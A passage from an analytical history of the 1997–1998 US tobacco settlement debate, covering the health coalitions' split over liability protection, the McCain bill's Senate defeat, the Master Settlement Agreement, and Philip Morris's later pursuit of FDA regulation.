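1. The courts might strike down the FDA's authority over tobacco, and only Congress could make it secure.
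2. Congress was unlikely to act against the companies' opposition, and the companies would not consent without liability protection.
3. Lawsuits had achieved little. No private plaintiff had ever collected money from a cigarette company, and the states could lose as well.
4. Each year of delay meant more young smokers, many of whom would die early.

Health groups should therefore accept some liability protection if the health terms were strong enough.

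The worry about the FDA proved correct. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 2000, and Congress did not give it authority over tobacco until 2009. In *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry*, Givel and Glantz (2004) compared the 1997 terms with what advocates had won in the six years since, to see whether the movement had missed an opportunity. They concluded that it largely had not, except on FDA regulation. Glantz had led the opposition to the deal, so his concession is more persuasive than his favourable view of the other outcomes.

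It is harder to judge whether Congress needed the industry's consent. The AMA task force thought FDA legislation had a better chance with the companies' support than without it. By January 1998 Myers was more optimistic, and told the Los Angeles Times that his answer about what Congress could achieve would have been different "two months ago or 12 months ago." The next month Senator Kent Conrad of North Dakota introduced a strong bill with no liability protection, and dozens of Democrats sponsored it. Bloch and colleagues admired the bill but admitted that everyone involved knew it had no chance of passing. The companies' consent mattered most for the advertising limits, because of the First Amendment.

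Supporters of a deal were less convincing when they dismissed lawsuits, since cigarette makers would hardly have offered $368.5 billion to escape suits that could not hurt them. The AMA task force thought class actions and the state suits had improved plaintiffs' chances, and that fear of liability probably influenced companies more than regulation did, though less predictably. It considered losing that deterrent a major disadvantage but still recommended an improved settlement.

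That position is coherent, since escaping the risk of bankruptcy could have been worth more to the companies than the lawsuits were to public health. But in 1997 nobody knew how often plaintiffs would win.

ENACT's members talked most about delay. At the launch Smoak said that almost 300,000 children had taken their first puff since June. The Heart Association estimated that a million young people became regular smokers each year and that about a third of them would die prematurely. If a deal had cut that million by 30 per cent, the settlement's target for the fifth year, each year without it would have led to about 100,000 additional early deaths (1,000,000 × 0.30 × 1/3). The true figure would probably have been lower, since the Congressional Budget Office doubted that the industry would meet the target, but it would still have been large. However, limits on lawsuits might last for decades,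 much longer than a year's delay, and the task force itself expected the companies to have little reason to negotiate again afterwards. The American Academy of Family Physicians, an ENACT member, said it was more important to get a strong settlement than a quick one.

### The argument for refusing it

Save Lives, Not Tobacco accepted that a good federal law would save lives. Its members refused to pay for one with liability protection, for these reasons:

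1. Lawsuits were the movement's strongest lever. They had forced the companies to negotiate and had exposed their internal documents.
2. Once Congress limited lawsuits, the companies would have no reason to concede anything more.
3. The companies had gained from past compromises in Washington, and a long, complicated bill would give their lobbyists many chances to insert loopholes or preempt local laws.
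4. The right to sue belonged to injured smokers, and no industry deserved special protection from them.

The documents were good evidence of what lawsuits could do. In *Health, Grassroots Groups to Clinton, Congress* (1998), the release that announced the Save Lives, Not Tobacco coalition, Garrison pointed to R.J. Reynolds papers about Joe Camel that a California suit had just made public. Minnesota's suit later forced the disclosure of millions more pages. Someone had leaked the Brown & Williamson papers in 1994, but lawsuits reached files that no one had leaked.

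While the groups were arguing, Mississippi settled its suit against the industry in July 1997 for $3.3 billion, Florida in August for $11.3 billion and Texas in January 1998 for $15.3 billion. None of the three gave the industry liability protection. Opponents of the global settlement took this as proof that states could win money and health concessions without it. The proof was incomplete, because Florida's strict limits on billboards applied only in Florida and no state could settle the question of the FDA's authority. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids replied that only a national policy could go beyond what single states might achieve.

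The AMA task force agreed with Save Lives almost word for word about the companies' future incentives, but they drew different conclusions. Save Lives concluded that there should be no trade, and the task force that the health terms had to be right the first time. The task force's conclusion required more trust in Congress, because once the groups had endorsed a trade, they could not be sure of keeping strong terms in a bill.

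Past compromises were weaker evidence against the settlement than its opponents suggested. The 1965 warning-label law and the broadcast ban that followed had served the companies well, but the companies faced much less danger in court then and were in a strong bargaining position. Participants also drew different lessons from the 1965 law. Pertschuk had helped push it through Congress as a Senate aide, and Washington Monthly suggests that he learned from the experience to value small advances. Glantz saw the law as a warning against making deals at all.

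The claim about smokers' right to sue differed from the others because no improvement in the health terms could answer it. Save Lives took "first, do no harm" as its maxim and would not accept a harm in exchange for a benefit. In *Statement by Public Citizen President Joan Claybrook*, Claybrook (1998) added that other industries would seek the same treatment if one as guilty as tobacco received it. A reasonable objection to putting this right above everything else is that a strong law would have kept some teenagers from ever smoking, so they would have had no injury to sue over. Someone who weighs those teenagers against the plaintiffs can accept a limited trade, unless they think the plaintiffs' rights should not be traded at all. This disagreement helps explain why better terms alone could not bring the coalitions together.

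### Who could speak for the movement

The tobacco control movement had no elected leaders and no procedure for choosing a negotiator. Many advocates therefore objected to Myers's presence in the talks, whatever the terms. Bloch and colleagues recall that a majority thought it wrong for tobacco control organisations to negotiate secretly with the industry. Some predicted that people would mistake Myers's presence for the movement's approval. Others answered that the talks would go on regardless and that an experienced lawyer should be there to argue for public health.

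Nader made the harshest version of the charge while the talks were still under way. He wrote that Myers had attended the health coalition's strategy meetings while secretly meeting the other side, and had telephoned the heads of the cancer, heart and lung charities to get them to overrule their own staff in Washington. Myers denied that he represented the public health community, but Nader thought the denial useless because the companies would treat him as its representative whatever he said. Nader argued that Myers could prevent this only by leaving the talks.

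Novelli and Myers had already explained the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' role in a joint statement on 16 April. They wrote that Myers had joined the talks to represent public health views and to keep anyone from bargaining away the FDA's authority. They said they had consulted the leaders of five large organisations, and that any proposal would need review by health groups, Congress and the public. In May the Campaign and its four allies added that the talks did not oblige any of them to accept the result. They denied being "advocates for a deal" and listed principles for any resolution, including that victims' rights to compensation "should not be abridged."

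This reply dealt with Myers's formal authority, since he had not committed anyone to anything, but not with the complaint about secrecy. Consulting the leaders of the big charities was also close to what Nader had accused him of doing. The Campaign's later conduct further damaged its case. The package plainly limited victims' rights to sue, but within two days of the June announcement a Campaign spokesperson said the group would urge Congress to pass it and expected the tobacco companies to do the same.

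Some of the attacks on Myers were unfair. A group linked to Nader picketed the Campaign's offices with fliers that showed Myers and Novelli as "wanted" men. The group suggested that the Campaign hoped to make millions from administering the settlement's funds, and the story persisted long after the Campaign had pledged to take none of the money.

Opponents of the deal had no mandate from the whole movement either. The movement came closest to a vote in two large organisations, the AMA and the American Public Health Association, whose grassroots governing bodies opposed special legal protection for the industry. In the AMA, members' representatives thus disagreed with trustees who had endorsed the task force's conditional support. The two bodies' opposition is some evidence that Myers's critics were closer to ordinary members than the national leaders were. But doctors and health officials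 could not speak for the smokers whose claims were at stake, and those smokers had no organisation in either coalition.

### The joint position of 17 February 1998

Members of Congress still wanted the health groups to agree on a position. In January Senator John McCain of Arizona, whose committee would help write the legislation, wrote to 34 of the groups about the importance of a common position. Koop and Myers led the effort to find one. On 17 February Koop and Kessler presented a letter to the leaders of the House and Senate at a press conference on Capitol Hill. A draft of the letter in White House files lists signatories from 22 of the 23 organisations on the Koop-Kessler committee. The exception was Pertschuk's Advocacy Institute.

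In the letter they opposed "immunity against liability for past, present or future misdeeds." The draft went further, with a request that Congress keep every legal remedy available and not make it harder for groups of people to recover damages, which would rule out a ban on class actions. It also listed shared demands about the FDA, secondhand smoke and preemption, and gave $1.50 a pack as a starting point for price increases. Save Lives had asked for at least $2, and the AMA's task force for about $1.

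California Healthline's *Settlement*, another press digest, quotes the response of an industry spokesman, Steve Duchesne, who called the limits on liability essential and said the companies might otherwise face ruin and be unable to meet their obligations. The Los Angeles Times reported that the letter had largely ended the groups' internal split.

The signatories agreed that immunity was wrong but did not define it, so they could still disagree about a yearly cap on damages. They also did not say whether they would oppose a bill that combined strong health measures with some liability protection. In a separate letter to Koop and Kessler dated 16 February, the Cancer Society, the Heart Association, the Campaign, the College of Chest Physicians and Partnership for Prevention had already said they were willing to support legislation that "addresses the tobacco industry's liability in some limited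 way." According to Bloch and colleagues, the letter's release surprised Koop and Kessler.

ENACT adopted a formal position at about the same time, in a statement dated 18 February. The coalition said that any liability provisions must not weaken victims' rights to compensation or the courts' ability to protect public health, but that it would judge a bill "in its entirety." Opponents understood this to mean that ENACT would still accept some liability protection for the industry. They were probably right, since ENACT would have had little reason to include the phrase if it had meant to reject every bill with such protection.

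The joint letter made liability protection harder for health groups to defend in public. In April, the Heart Association's chief executive asked in *Statement of M. Cass Wheeler* (1998) why McCain's bill contained any immunity when the industry was no longer part of the negotiations. But a White House memo written that month still described ENACT's members as generally more moderate than Koop and Kessler.

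### Two accounts by participants

The fullest accounts of the division come from people who took part in it. Michele Bloch, lead author on the 1998 article, helped run communications for Save Lives. Daynard had represented plaintiffs against the tobacco companies, and Ruth Roemer was a past president of the American Public Health Association. Pertschuk interviewed many of the participants and collected their emails for *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001). He was a friend of Myers, and the book partly defends him.

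Bloch and colleagues describe two reasonable views of how to make progress. ENACT followed the usual practice in Congress, where powerful interests bargain privately until each is better off. Save Lives put accountability first. They say that principled people took both sides and that the coalitions wasted time fighting each other. But they ultimately blame Congress for the lack of a law, and regard the division as one of several harmful factors.

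Pertschuk is much harder on the movement. According to Publishers Weekly, he concludes that the industry weakened the 1998 bill but the "killing blows" came from tobacco control's own leaders. He thought they had wasted a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity because too many of them could not stop fighting. He quotes James Tierney, the former attorney general of Maine, who believed that "the fight against the tobacco industry is as addictive as nicotine itself." Pertschuk concedes that Myers made mistakes, above all failing to keep important advocates informed early on, which left Glantz free to give them his own version of events.

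The two accounts have more in common than their authors' loyalties would suggest, and Bloch and her co-authors thank Pertschuk for reviewing their article. Both accounts treat disunity as a serious failure, but neither fully addresses how hard it would have been to avoid. Bloch and her co-authors wish the groups had united behind a common strategy, yet they also show that the coalitions started from incompatible premises about the right to sue. Pertschuk's preferred outcome would have required Save Lives to give up its founding principle. Advocates could have treated each other better and shared information sooner, but one coalition would still have had to give way on liability protection.

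## The McCain bill, its defeat and the states' own settlement

Senator John McCain's Commerce Committee took on most of the work of turning the global settlement into law. Its bill, S. 1415, would have required more of the companies than they had accepted in June 1997 and given them less in return. Senators debated it for four weeks from 18 May 1998, until a minority blocked it on 17 June. The attorneys general then resumed negotiations with the companies and signed a narrower contract that did not need congressional approval.

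### What the bill demanded

The bill would have cost the companies $516 billion over 25 years, according to Redhead and Feder, compared with $368.5 billion under the settlement. It would have raised the price of a pack by about $1.10, phased in over five years, while the settlement would have added about 63 cents. If smokers responded to price as the Congressional Budget Office assumed, the bill would have cut cigarette sales by about 22 per cent, compared with 13 per cent under the settlement.

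Bill Frist, a Republican senator from Tennessee, supplied the bill's language on the FDA. It put tobacco in a new chapter of its own, so tobacco products would not have to meet the requirement that drugs and devices be safe and effective. Instead, the FDA would have to show that a rule was "appropriate for the protection of public health", taking into account its effects on both smokers and non-smokers.

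Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459*, a page in an archive of congressional votes, summarises the bill as it left the committee. The FDA could set product standards, even eliminating nicotine where appropriate, and new products would need its approval before sale. States could not set different product standards without a waiver, but they could pass stricter laws on smoking in public buildings.

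Health officials still disliked the new chapter. Courts and regulators had spent more than two decades working out what the medical device rules meant, and the officials feared that untested language would let the companies challenge every FDA action. Senators never debated the FDA provisions on the floor.

The bill kept the settlement's look-back targets, added one of 15 per cent in the third year, and raised the penalties. John Kerry of Massachusetts, who managed the bill for the Democrats, set out the penalties in the debate of 21 May (Congressional Record, *National Tobacco Policy and Youth Smoking Reduction Act*, 1998). The industry would pay $80 million for each of the first five percentage points by which it missed a target, $160 million for each of the next five and $240 million for each point beyond ten. A 20-point miss would have cost $3.6 billion, compared with $1.6 billion under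 the settlement. These figures describe the bill as it stood in May, because on 4 June the Senate refused to kill an amendment that rewrote this part of it.

### How the liability protection shrank

Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts told the Senate that the committee's first draft contained every liability protection in the settlement. Shortly before voting, the committee removed the bans on class actions and punitive damages. The version it approved barred claims based on addiction alone and capped the industry's total payments to plaintiffs at $6.5 billion a year.

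The companies withdrew their support in April. Don Nickles of Oklahoma, who led a Republican task force on the bill, summed up their complaint by saying that Congress had increased the price, the penalties and everything else, and had given them very little legal protection. By then the companies were asking for less than in 1997. Washington Monthly reports that they had given up on broad immunity and wanted predictable yearly caps, with limits on punitive damages in some cases. The committee's cap met part of that request, but the bill would have cost almost $150 billion more than the deal they had signed.

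McCain and Kerry revised the bill again for the floor. Their version, known as the managers' amendment, allowed addiction claims and suits against the cigarette makers' parent companies. It raised the cap to $8 billion a year, rising with inflation. Plaintiffs whose awards went over the cap would collect the rest in later years. The cap would protect a company only if it signed a binding agreement to obey the advertising limits and pay the look-back penalties, even if a court later found them unconstitutional. A company that didn't sign would face unlimited suits, as before.

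Kerry argued that Congress would gain advertising limits it could not impose by law, and would give up only some control over when plaintiffs were paid. Kennedy objected that the cap covered future misconduct as well as past, which would weaken the companies' incentive to avoid wrongdoing. He also thought the cap was unnecessary unless awards reached it, in which case sick people would have to wait for money they had won.

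Kennedy's argument overlooks how much investors valued predictability. Even a limit that the industry never reached could have been worth a great deal to the companies while costing plaintiffs little, which made it one of the less expensive concessions Congress could offer. It might not have brought the companies back, though, since they had already rejected a bill that contained a limit.

Senators Judd Gregg, a Republican from New Hampshire, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat from Vermont, proposed to remove the cap. On 21 May, a motion to table and thereby kill their amendment failed by 37 votes to 61 (Senate Democrats, *Senate Roll Call Vote #00145*, 1998). By 17 June the bill placed no limit on the companies' liability.

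The companies spent $40 million on advertisements that portrayed the bill as a massive tax increase to pay for new government spending. Kerry doubted that price was their real objection. He calculated that if every state settled on terms like those of Mississippi and Minnesota, the total would be about what the $1.10 would raise. Smokers would have paid most of the bill's cost, as they would have under the 1997 settlement, which the same companies had signed.

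### Four weeks on the Senate floor

On 20 May the Senate rejected an amendment from John Ashcroft of Missouri that would have removed the price increase, and one from Kennedy that would have raised it to $1.50 a pack. California Healthline's *TOBACCO* reports that President Clinton endorsed the bill that week. He also criticised Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, for removing a plan by Wendell Ford of Kentucky to help tobacco farmers.

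On 5 June, Lott said there would be no bill unless senators added tax relief for married couples and something on illegal drugs, according to Tom Harkin of Iowa, who quoted him in the Congressional Record (1998) for 17 June. Two days later, in Harkin's account, Lott complained that the bill had gone far beyond teenage smoking and that "greed has set in."

The Senate added both. On 9 June it adopted an anti-drug amendment from Paul Coverdell of Georgia. The next day Phil Gramm of Texas offered an amendment to reduce the "marriage penalty", a feature of the tax code that makes some couples pay more than they would if single. The amendment would also have let self-employed people deduct the full cost of their health insurance. The Senate voted 50 to 48 against tabling it, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00154*. On 16 June the Senate adopted a limit on the fees of the states'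 private lawyers.

Dianne Feinstein of California said the drug and tax amendments took about $48 billion from the bill and used up nearly all the money for public health.

To force a final vote, supporters needed 60 senators to end debate, a step called cloture. They tried four times.

| Date | Who filed the motion | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Tom Daschle, Democratic leader | 42 | 56 |
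| 10 June | Kent Conrad, Democrat | 43 | 55 |
| 11 June | Daschle | 43 | 56 |
| 17 June | Lott, Republican leader | 57 | 42 |

The early votes followed party lines. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1998) shows that every Republican who voted on 11 June, including McCain, voted no. William Novelli of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids treated the 9 June vote as a dispute about "partisan procedural issues" rather than a verdict on the bill in the group's *Tobacco-Free Kids Reacts To Senate Cloture Vote On McCain Bill* (1998).

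Lott filed the last motion himself but announced that he would vote against it, saying he wanted to see how senators would vote. Daschle said he had never heard of a leader doing that, and Lott replied that leaders did it quite often. According to California Healthline, Ford and Charles Robb of Virginia, both from tobacco states, were the only Democrats to vote no. At least 14 Republicans must have voted yes, but the motion still fell three votes short.

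Ted Stevens of Alaska, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, then objected that the bill broke the Budget Act's limits. Waiving those limits also took 60 votes, and the attempt failed with 53 in favor and 46 against. The bill went back to the Commerce Committee and never returned to the floor.

### Why the bill failed

Democrats blamed the tobacco industry and the Republican Party. Claybrook (1998), in *Watch the Money, See the Votes*, cited the $2.6 million the industry had given the party in 1997 and the $922,000 it had given Republican candidates over five years. A complaint to the Federal Election Commission later that month alleged that Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky had said the industry promised an advertising campaign for candidates who voted against cloture.

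These payments do not show that money changed anyone's vote. Companies often give to politicians who already agree with them, and senators from tobacco states also had to consider the farmers and factory workers they represented. Stevens, who raised the budget objection, said he took no tobacco contributions.

The $40 million advertising campaign may have had more influence. It cost more than ten times as much as the contributions Claybrook listed, and its message about taxes recurred in speeches against the bill. Clinton (1998), in *Remarks on Senate Action on Tobacco Legislation and an Exchange With Reporters*, complained that nobody had answered it. But he did not say how many senators it had persuaded, which would be hard to find out.

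The evidence against the Republican leadership is stronger, because much of what it did was public. Lott demanded expensive amendments, complained about what the bill had become, and opposed his own motion to end debate. A majority leader who wanted the bill to pass could probably have found the three missing votes. In his defence, Lott said the Senate had spent about 80 hours on the bill and could face about seven more rounds of the same procedure even after cloture. He had also allowed weeks of debate on a bill that many conservatives in his party disliked.

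It is less clear that the amendments sank the bill. They took money from its health budget and gave opponents something to complain about. Yet votes for cloture rose from 43 on 11 June, when the bill already included the drug and tax amendments, to 57 on 17 June, after the Senate had added the limit on lawyers' fees. Some Republicans may have voted yes because of the additions. Opponents could also have raised the budget objection without them, since Stevens said senators had known all along that the bill broke the Budget Act. He cited two parts of the bill, at $28 billion and $18 billion over 25 years, one of which was aid to tobacco farmers.

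Michael Pertschuk put more of the blame on the tobacco control movement's own leaders. His argument, applied to the Senate, would be that health groups refused to defend a liability cap, the companies withdrew when their protection from liability dwindled, and no bill could pass over the companies' opposition.

Speeches by three senators partly support this. Robb's first objection on 17 June was that the bill had no cap, which he thought necessary to get the companies to accept advertising limits. Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas wanted a bill closer to the 1997 agreement. Slade Gorton of Washington had called the bill "a responsible approach" on 21 May, when it still had the cap, but by 17 June he thought it was not remotely responsible and complained that its advertising limits were unconstitutional without the companies' agreement. Three more votes would have been enough for cloture, but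 all three senators had other complaints, and Robb had voted against cloture before.

There are also good reasons to doubt Pertschuk's claim. The companies left in April, when the bill still had a cap, so keeping the cap would probably not have brought them back without a lower price or a return to the ban on class actions. Senators also didn't need health groups to tell them to oppose liability protection. Kennedy had spoken against such protection in April 1997, before the settlement existed. Nickles, who disliked the bill for different reasons, had told colleagues from the outset that Congress should not pass a total ban on class actions against one industry. Supporters of the cap would have had to win over 13 of the 61 senators who voted to keep the Gregg-Leahy amendment alive in order to defeat it.

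By June the health groups were not trying to stop the bill. In the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *ENACT Reacts To Senate Cloture Vote On Tobacco Control Legislation* (1998), ENACT, the coalition that had been open to some liability protection, urged senators to move the bill forward. Claybrook, whose organisation belonged to the rival coalition, condemned the bill's defeat.

The groups' joint letter against immunity in February probably made it easier for senators to strip the companies' protection, and so helped turn the companies against the bill. The movement's leaders were therefore probably one cause of its defeat, but not the decisive one, given what Lott did in June and how much the companies spent.

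### The Master Settlement Agreement

The defeat left most of the states' suits unresolved. Minnesota had settled separately on 8 May, after Mississippi, Florida and Texas. The companies resumed talks with the other states, and 46 of them signed the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard on 23 November 1998. The companies promised to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying in perpetuity after that. The four earlier settlements added about $40 billion.

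The MSA ended cigarette billboards, cartoon characters in advertisements, and caps and T-shirts with cigarette brands. It did not ban human figures in advertisements or remove vending machines, as the 1997 settlement would have. Because it was a contract, it could not give the FDA authority over tobacco. It also had no look-back penalties, licences for retailers or limits on smoking indoors. It protected the companies from further suits by the states and local governments over the same claims, but not from class actions or suits by smokers, insurers or labour unions.

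| | 1997 settlement | McCain bill | MSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | $516 billion | $206 billion, plus $40 billion from four earlier state settlements |
| Price rise per pack | About 63 cents | About $1.10 | About 41 cents, if all 50 states' payments are spread over 24 billion packs a year |
| FDA authority | Yes, with special conditions | Yes, under a new chapter of the law | None |
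| Look-back penalties | $80 million a point, up to $2 billion a year | $80 million to $240 million a point, as of May | None |
| Class actions | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Punitive damages | Banned for past conduct | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yearly cap on payments to plaintiffs | $2 billion, rising to $5 billion | $6.5 billion in committee, $8 billion in May, none by 17 June | None |
| Needed an act of Congress | Yes | Yes | No |

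The MSA disappointed people from both of the old coalitions. HHS recounts that John Seffrin of the Cancer Society, a leader of ENACT, found the contrast between the MSA and the 1997 plan startling. Among other things, the earlier plan would have set aside $2.5 billion a year for tobacco prevention and control. William Godshall of Smokefree Pennsylvania, who had opposed the 1997 settlement, thought the MSA did much more for the manufacturers than for public health. In *Giving 10% to gain eternity*, Godshall reported that most of the court challenges by health advocates, hospitals and counties were failing. He believed the industry had come out of the state suits more powerful than before.

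Godshall's complaint about "unprecedented future legal protection" is fair as far as governments are concerned, since the states gave up future claims as well as past ones. The protection was still much narrower than the companies had sought in 1997. The MSA also made it harder for new cigarette makers to undercut the companies that signed.

### Prices, youth smoking and the states' money

The clearest effect of the MSA was on prices. The largest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack as the agreement was signed, roughly what the payments to all the states would cost them. On the Congressional Budget Office's assumption, a rise of that size would reduce sales by about 9 per cent. This would benefit health, but the reduction is less than half of what the McCain bill's price increase would have achieved on the same assumption.

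Youth smoking fell too, but it is harder to say how much the MSA contributed. According to figures that Nickles gave the Senate, the share of high-school seniors who had smoked in the previous month rose from 27.8 per cent in 1992 to 36.5 per cent in 1997. By 2003 it had dropped by roughly a third, to about 24 per cent. The MSA's price increase must have contributed, since teenagers are sensitive to price, and the end of billboards and cartoons may have helped. But many states also raised cigarette taxes in those years, and the companies increased prices further. In a 2004 commentary cited by HHS, Jeffrey Koplan saw clear successes but thought their size was "yet to be determined."

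The fall also complicates the case for look-back penalties. The 1997 settlement called for a 30 per cent cut in daily smoking by teenagers within five years. The figures for seniors measure something slightly different, but they suggest that a reduction of about that size was possible without the penalties. Youth smoking might still have fallen faster with them.

The MSA did not require states to spend any of their settlement money on tobacco control, and Godshall reported that only a few legislatures had set aside a significant amount for it. Washington Monthly later observed that states generally used the payments to fill potholes and cover budget shortfalls. In 2004, researchers cited by HHS called the lack of sustained funding for state programmes the agreement's biggest failure.

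The attorneys general won a large sum for their states without securing much of the public health programme that had justified the suits. Higher prices reduced smoking however the states spent the proceeds, but campaigns against smoking and help for people trying to quit depended on each state's legislature, where they had to compete for money with schools, roads and tax cuts.

### What refusal cost and what it saved

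Congress did not give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009, in an act that drew on the McCain bill's language. Supporters of a deal could therefore argue that refusing one had delayed regulation by more than a decade, while opponents could cite what happened in court.

The most important case was *Engle*, a class action on behalf of sick Florida smokers. The same lawyers had represented about 60,000 flight attendants exposed to smoke at work, in a case the industry settled in 1997 for a $300 million research fund and $49 million in legal fees. In 1999 the *Engle* jury found that cigarettes are addictive and cause 20 diseases, and that the companies had conspired to hide the dangers. It later awarded three smokers an average of more than $4 million, then ordered the companies to pay the whole class $145 billion in punitive damages.

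In 2006 the Florida Supreme Court threw out the $145 billion award and ended the class action, but it let former class members sue individually and rely on the jury's findings. They no longer had to prove that cigarettes are addictive or that the companies had concealed the risks, which removed much of the expense that had defeated earlier plaintiffs.

About 8,000 people filed suits. By the end of 2013, juries had decided 105 of them, and the smokers' side had won 71. By 2009, a separate trust fund had paid 42,553 class members $13,016 each, about $554 million in all.

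The 1997 settlement would have prevented nearly all of this. It would have ended *Engle* before the jury reached a verdict, along with a Louisiana class action that later won more than $240 million for programmes to help smokers quit. It would also have blocked the federal government's civil suit, in which a judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had defrauded the public. Each Florida smoker who sued would have had to prove everything from the beginning, and could not have sought punitive damages for past conduct, which help attract lawyers.

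The benefits of refusal were still limited. Smoking was killing about 400,000 Americans a year, and a little over 100 verdicts in five years could compensate very few of their families. Most of the individual wins also came in one state, because of an unusual ruling that nobody could have counted on in 1997. A strong federal law might have prevented far more illness than the courts could compensate, although the FDA would have needed to use its powers well and the companies would have fought it.

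The argument for refusal is also much weaker against the McCain bill than against the 1997 settlement. The managers' amendment allowed class actions, punitive damages and addiction claims, so *Engle* could have gone ahead. If the $145 billion award had survived, the $8 billion annual cap would have spread its payment over about 18 years, and longer if other plaintiffs won at the same time. The delay would have been a serious burden on people who were already ill, but they would have kept their right to sue. The country would also have had FDA authority over tobacco and a much larger price increase eleven years before the 2009 Act.

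Health groups never had a clear chance to choose that outcome. The companies had rejected the bill before the managers' amendment reached the floor, and 61 senators declined to protect the cap. The opponents of the 1997 settlement helped preserve rights that later proved valuable to thousands of smokers. The charge that they also gave up a decade of regulation holds only if a bill with a modest cap would have become law in 1998. The Senate votes make that look unlikely, even if every health group had supported the bill.

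## Why Philip Morris began asking for FDA regulation

In late February 2000, Philip Morris said it was open to some federal regulation of cigarettes. This confused people on both sides, because the company and its competitors were still asking the Supreme Court to strike down the FDA's 1996 rule. A veteran lobbyist for one competitor later told a reporter, "I find their positions to be nuts." Philip Morris had drafted an explanation for its annual meeting, and Barker cites the draft in *Thank You for Regulating* (2009), a law review article hostile to the change. In it, the company said it had opposed the FDA because the agency treated tobacco like a "medical product", but could support "sensible regulation" that respected adults' right to smoke and guided the industry towards less risky products.

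### What the Supreme Court decided

On 21 March the Court ruled, in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, that Congress had not given the agency authority over tobacco. The majority agreed with critics of the 1996 rule that, if drug and device law covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them as unsafe. But Congress had spent decades passing laws on cigarette labelling and advertising, which made sense only if cigarettes stayed on sale. As Redhead and Burrows explain in their updated analysis for Congress, *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, the justices thought a ban would plainly contradict what Congress intended. They therefore concluded that the law did not cover cigarettes.

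The obstacle to the FDA's 1996 rule was the statute's safety requirement, which the agency could not overcome with better evidence or a narrower rule. Only Congress could exempt cigarettes from that requirement, as Senator Bill Frist's chapter of the McCain bill would have done.

Philip Morris had won its case and did not have to pursue regulation. The ruling cannot explain its change of mind, which came earlier. SourceWatch's *Regulatory Strategy Project*, a page on the company's planning from a website that tracks corporate lobbying, lists a 27-page draft bill, dated 31 January 2000, to regulate tobacco under a separate chapter.

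### The evidence from internal documents

Most of what outsiders know about Philip Morris's private reasons comes from its own files. Lawsuits and settlements forced the cigarette companies to release millions of internal papers, which the University of California, San Francisco made searchable online. McDaniel and Malone used this archive for the main study of the company's reversal, *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005). They searched for terms such as "FDA" and "regulatory strategy", then used the results to choose further terms. They found about 18,000 documents and judged about 3,000 of them relevant.

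Philip Morris appears to have wanted FDA regulation largely because it believed its bad reputation was lowering its share price, weakening its political influence and demoralising its staff. Harvard, Johns Hopkins and the City University of New York had sold their tobacco shares, which mattered because stock analysts saw Philip Morris as a stock for institutions. By supporting FDA oversight, the company hoped to appear as the responsible maker of a risky product that informed adults choose to use, and to improve its position in court.

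Most of the relevant documents in the study date from 2000 and 2001, only 115 come from 2003, and none come from 2004. They therefore show much more about why the company wanted a bill than about how it bargained over the one Congress considered in 2004. By 2000 executives also knew that critics might one day read their memos, and may have written them with that in mind.

Malone was not a neutral reader of the documents. In UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), she urged caution about any bill "palatable to the world's largest tobacco company." The American Legacy Foundation, which ran anti-smoking advertisements, partly funded the study. But the documents are public, so readers can check her interpretation.

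### Project Sunrise

In 1995, five years before the reversal, Philip Morris's corporate affairs department began a long-term plan called Project Sunrise. Ellen Merlo, who ran the department, apparently wrote a presentation warning that the declining social acceptability of smoking "may prove our biggest challenge." Her staff imagined several versions of the United States in 2006 and prepared strategies for them.

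One strategy, called Fair Play, was meant to weaken the tobacco control movement. Its planners thought the movement's strength came from money, credibility and unity. Joshua Slavitt, a policy director, recommended collecting information on health groups, reducing their funding, attacking their leaders' credibility, and forming relationships with "moderate" groups. He thought preventing sales to minors was the best subject for cooperation. He expected advocates to quarrel whether or not a group accepted an offer. Philip Morris could publicize an acceptance or question the motives of a group that refused.

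PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation*, an article by a critic of the later bill, attributes the eventual split among health groups to this plan. There is good evidence that the company intended to divide them. A 1996 document proposed inviting opponents to support federal measures that the company favoured, as one way to divide their leaders. Consultants researched dozens of health groups between 1997 and 1999, and company staff approached local offices of the heart, lung and cancer charities.

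There is much less evidence that the plan caused the split. The documents that mention Project Sunrise by name end in 2000, before bargaining over an FDA bill became serious. Health groups had already divided in 1997 over whether to trade liability protection for regulation. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had made FDA authority its main goal in 1996, when Philip Morris still opposed it. The company did not treat the Campaign as a moderate group then, since a member of the Sunrise team told colleagues that Philip Morris had encouraged federal investigations of the Campaign. The company probably expected to benefit from disagreements it had not created.

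### The 1998 white paper

Mark Berlind, a Philip Morris lawyer who later negotiated over the FDA bill, made the case for supporting regulation in a 23-page confidential paper dated 1 October 1998, after the defeat of the McCain bill and before the Master Settlement Agreement. Anne Landman, a researcher of tobacco documents and a critic of the company, has published long extracts from it.

Berlind compared cigarettes with fatty foods, guns, alcohol and gambling. He found no case in which Congress had allowed "unelected agencies to either ban the product or mandate significant design changes" to reduce the risk to consumers. Governments mostly made sure that people knew the risks and then let them choose. He wanted the same for cigarettes. The government would study the inherent dangers of smoking, tell the public about them and check that manufacturers did not add to them. The company would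 support measures against youth smoking but oppose any limit on its advertising that it had not agreed to.

Berlind's main fear was the law's safety requirement, which he thought could lead to "a new Prohibition" if the FDA gained jurisdiction under the existing statute. He saw this risk as a reason to seek a new statute that ruled out a ban. The Supreme Court's majority later used almost the same reasoning about the safety requirement to deny the agency jurisdiction.

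Landman reads the paper as a plan to preserve the status quo, which is a fair description for 1998. But the regulation Berlind described was much weaker than the bill his company endorsed in 2004, which would have let the FDA order manufacturers to remove harmful compounds. Either Philip Morris had changed its view of what regulation it could accept, or it had made concessions to get a bill. Both explanations are hard to reconcile with the claim that the company simply wrote the law it wanted.

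### Motives on paper and motives inferred

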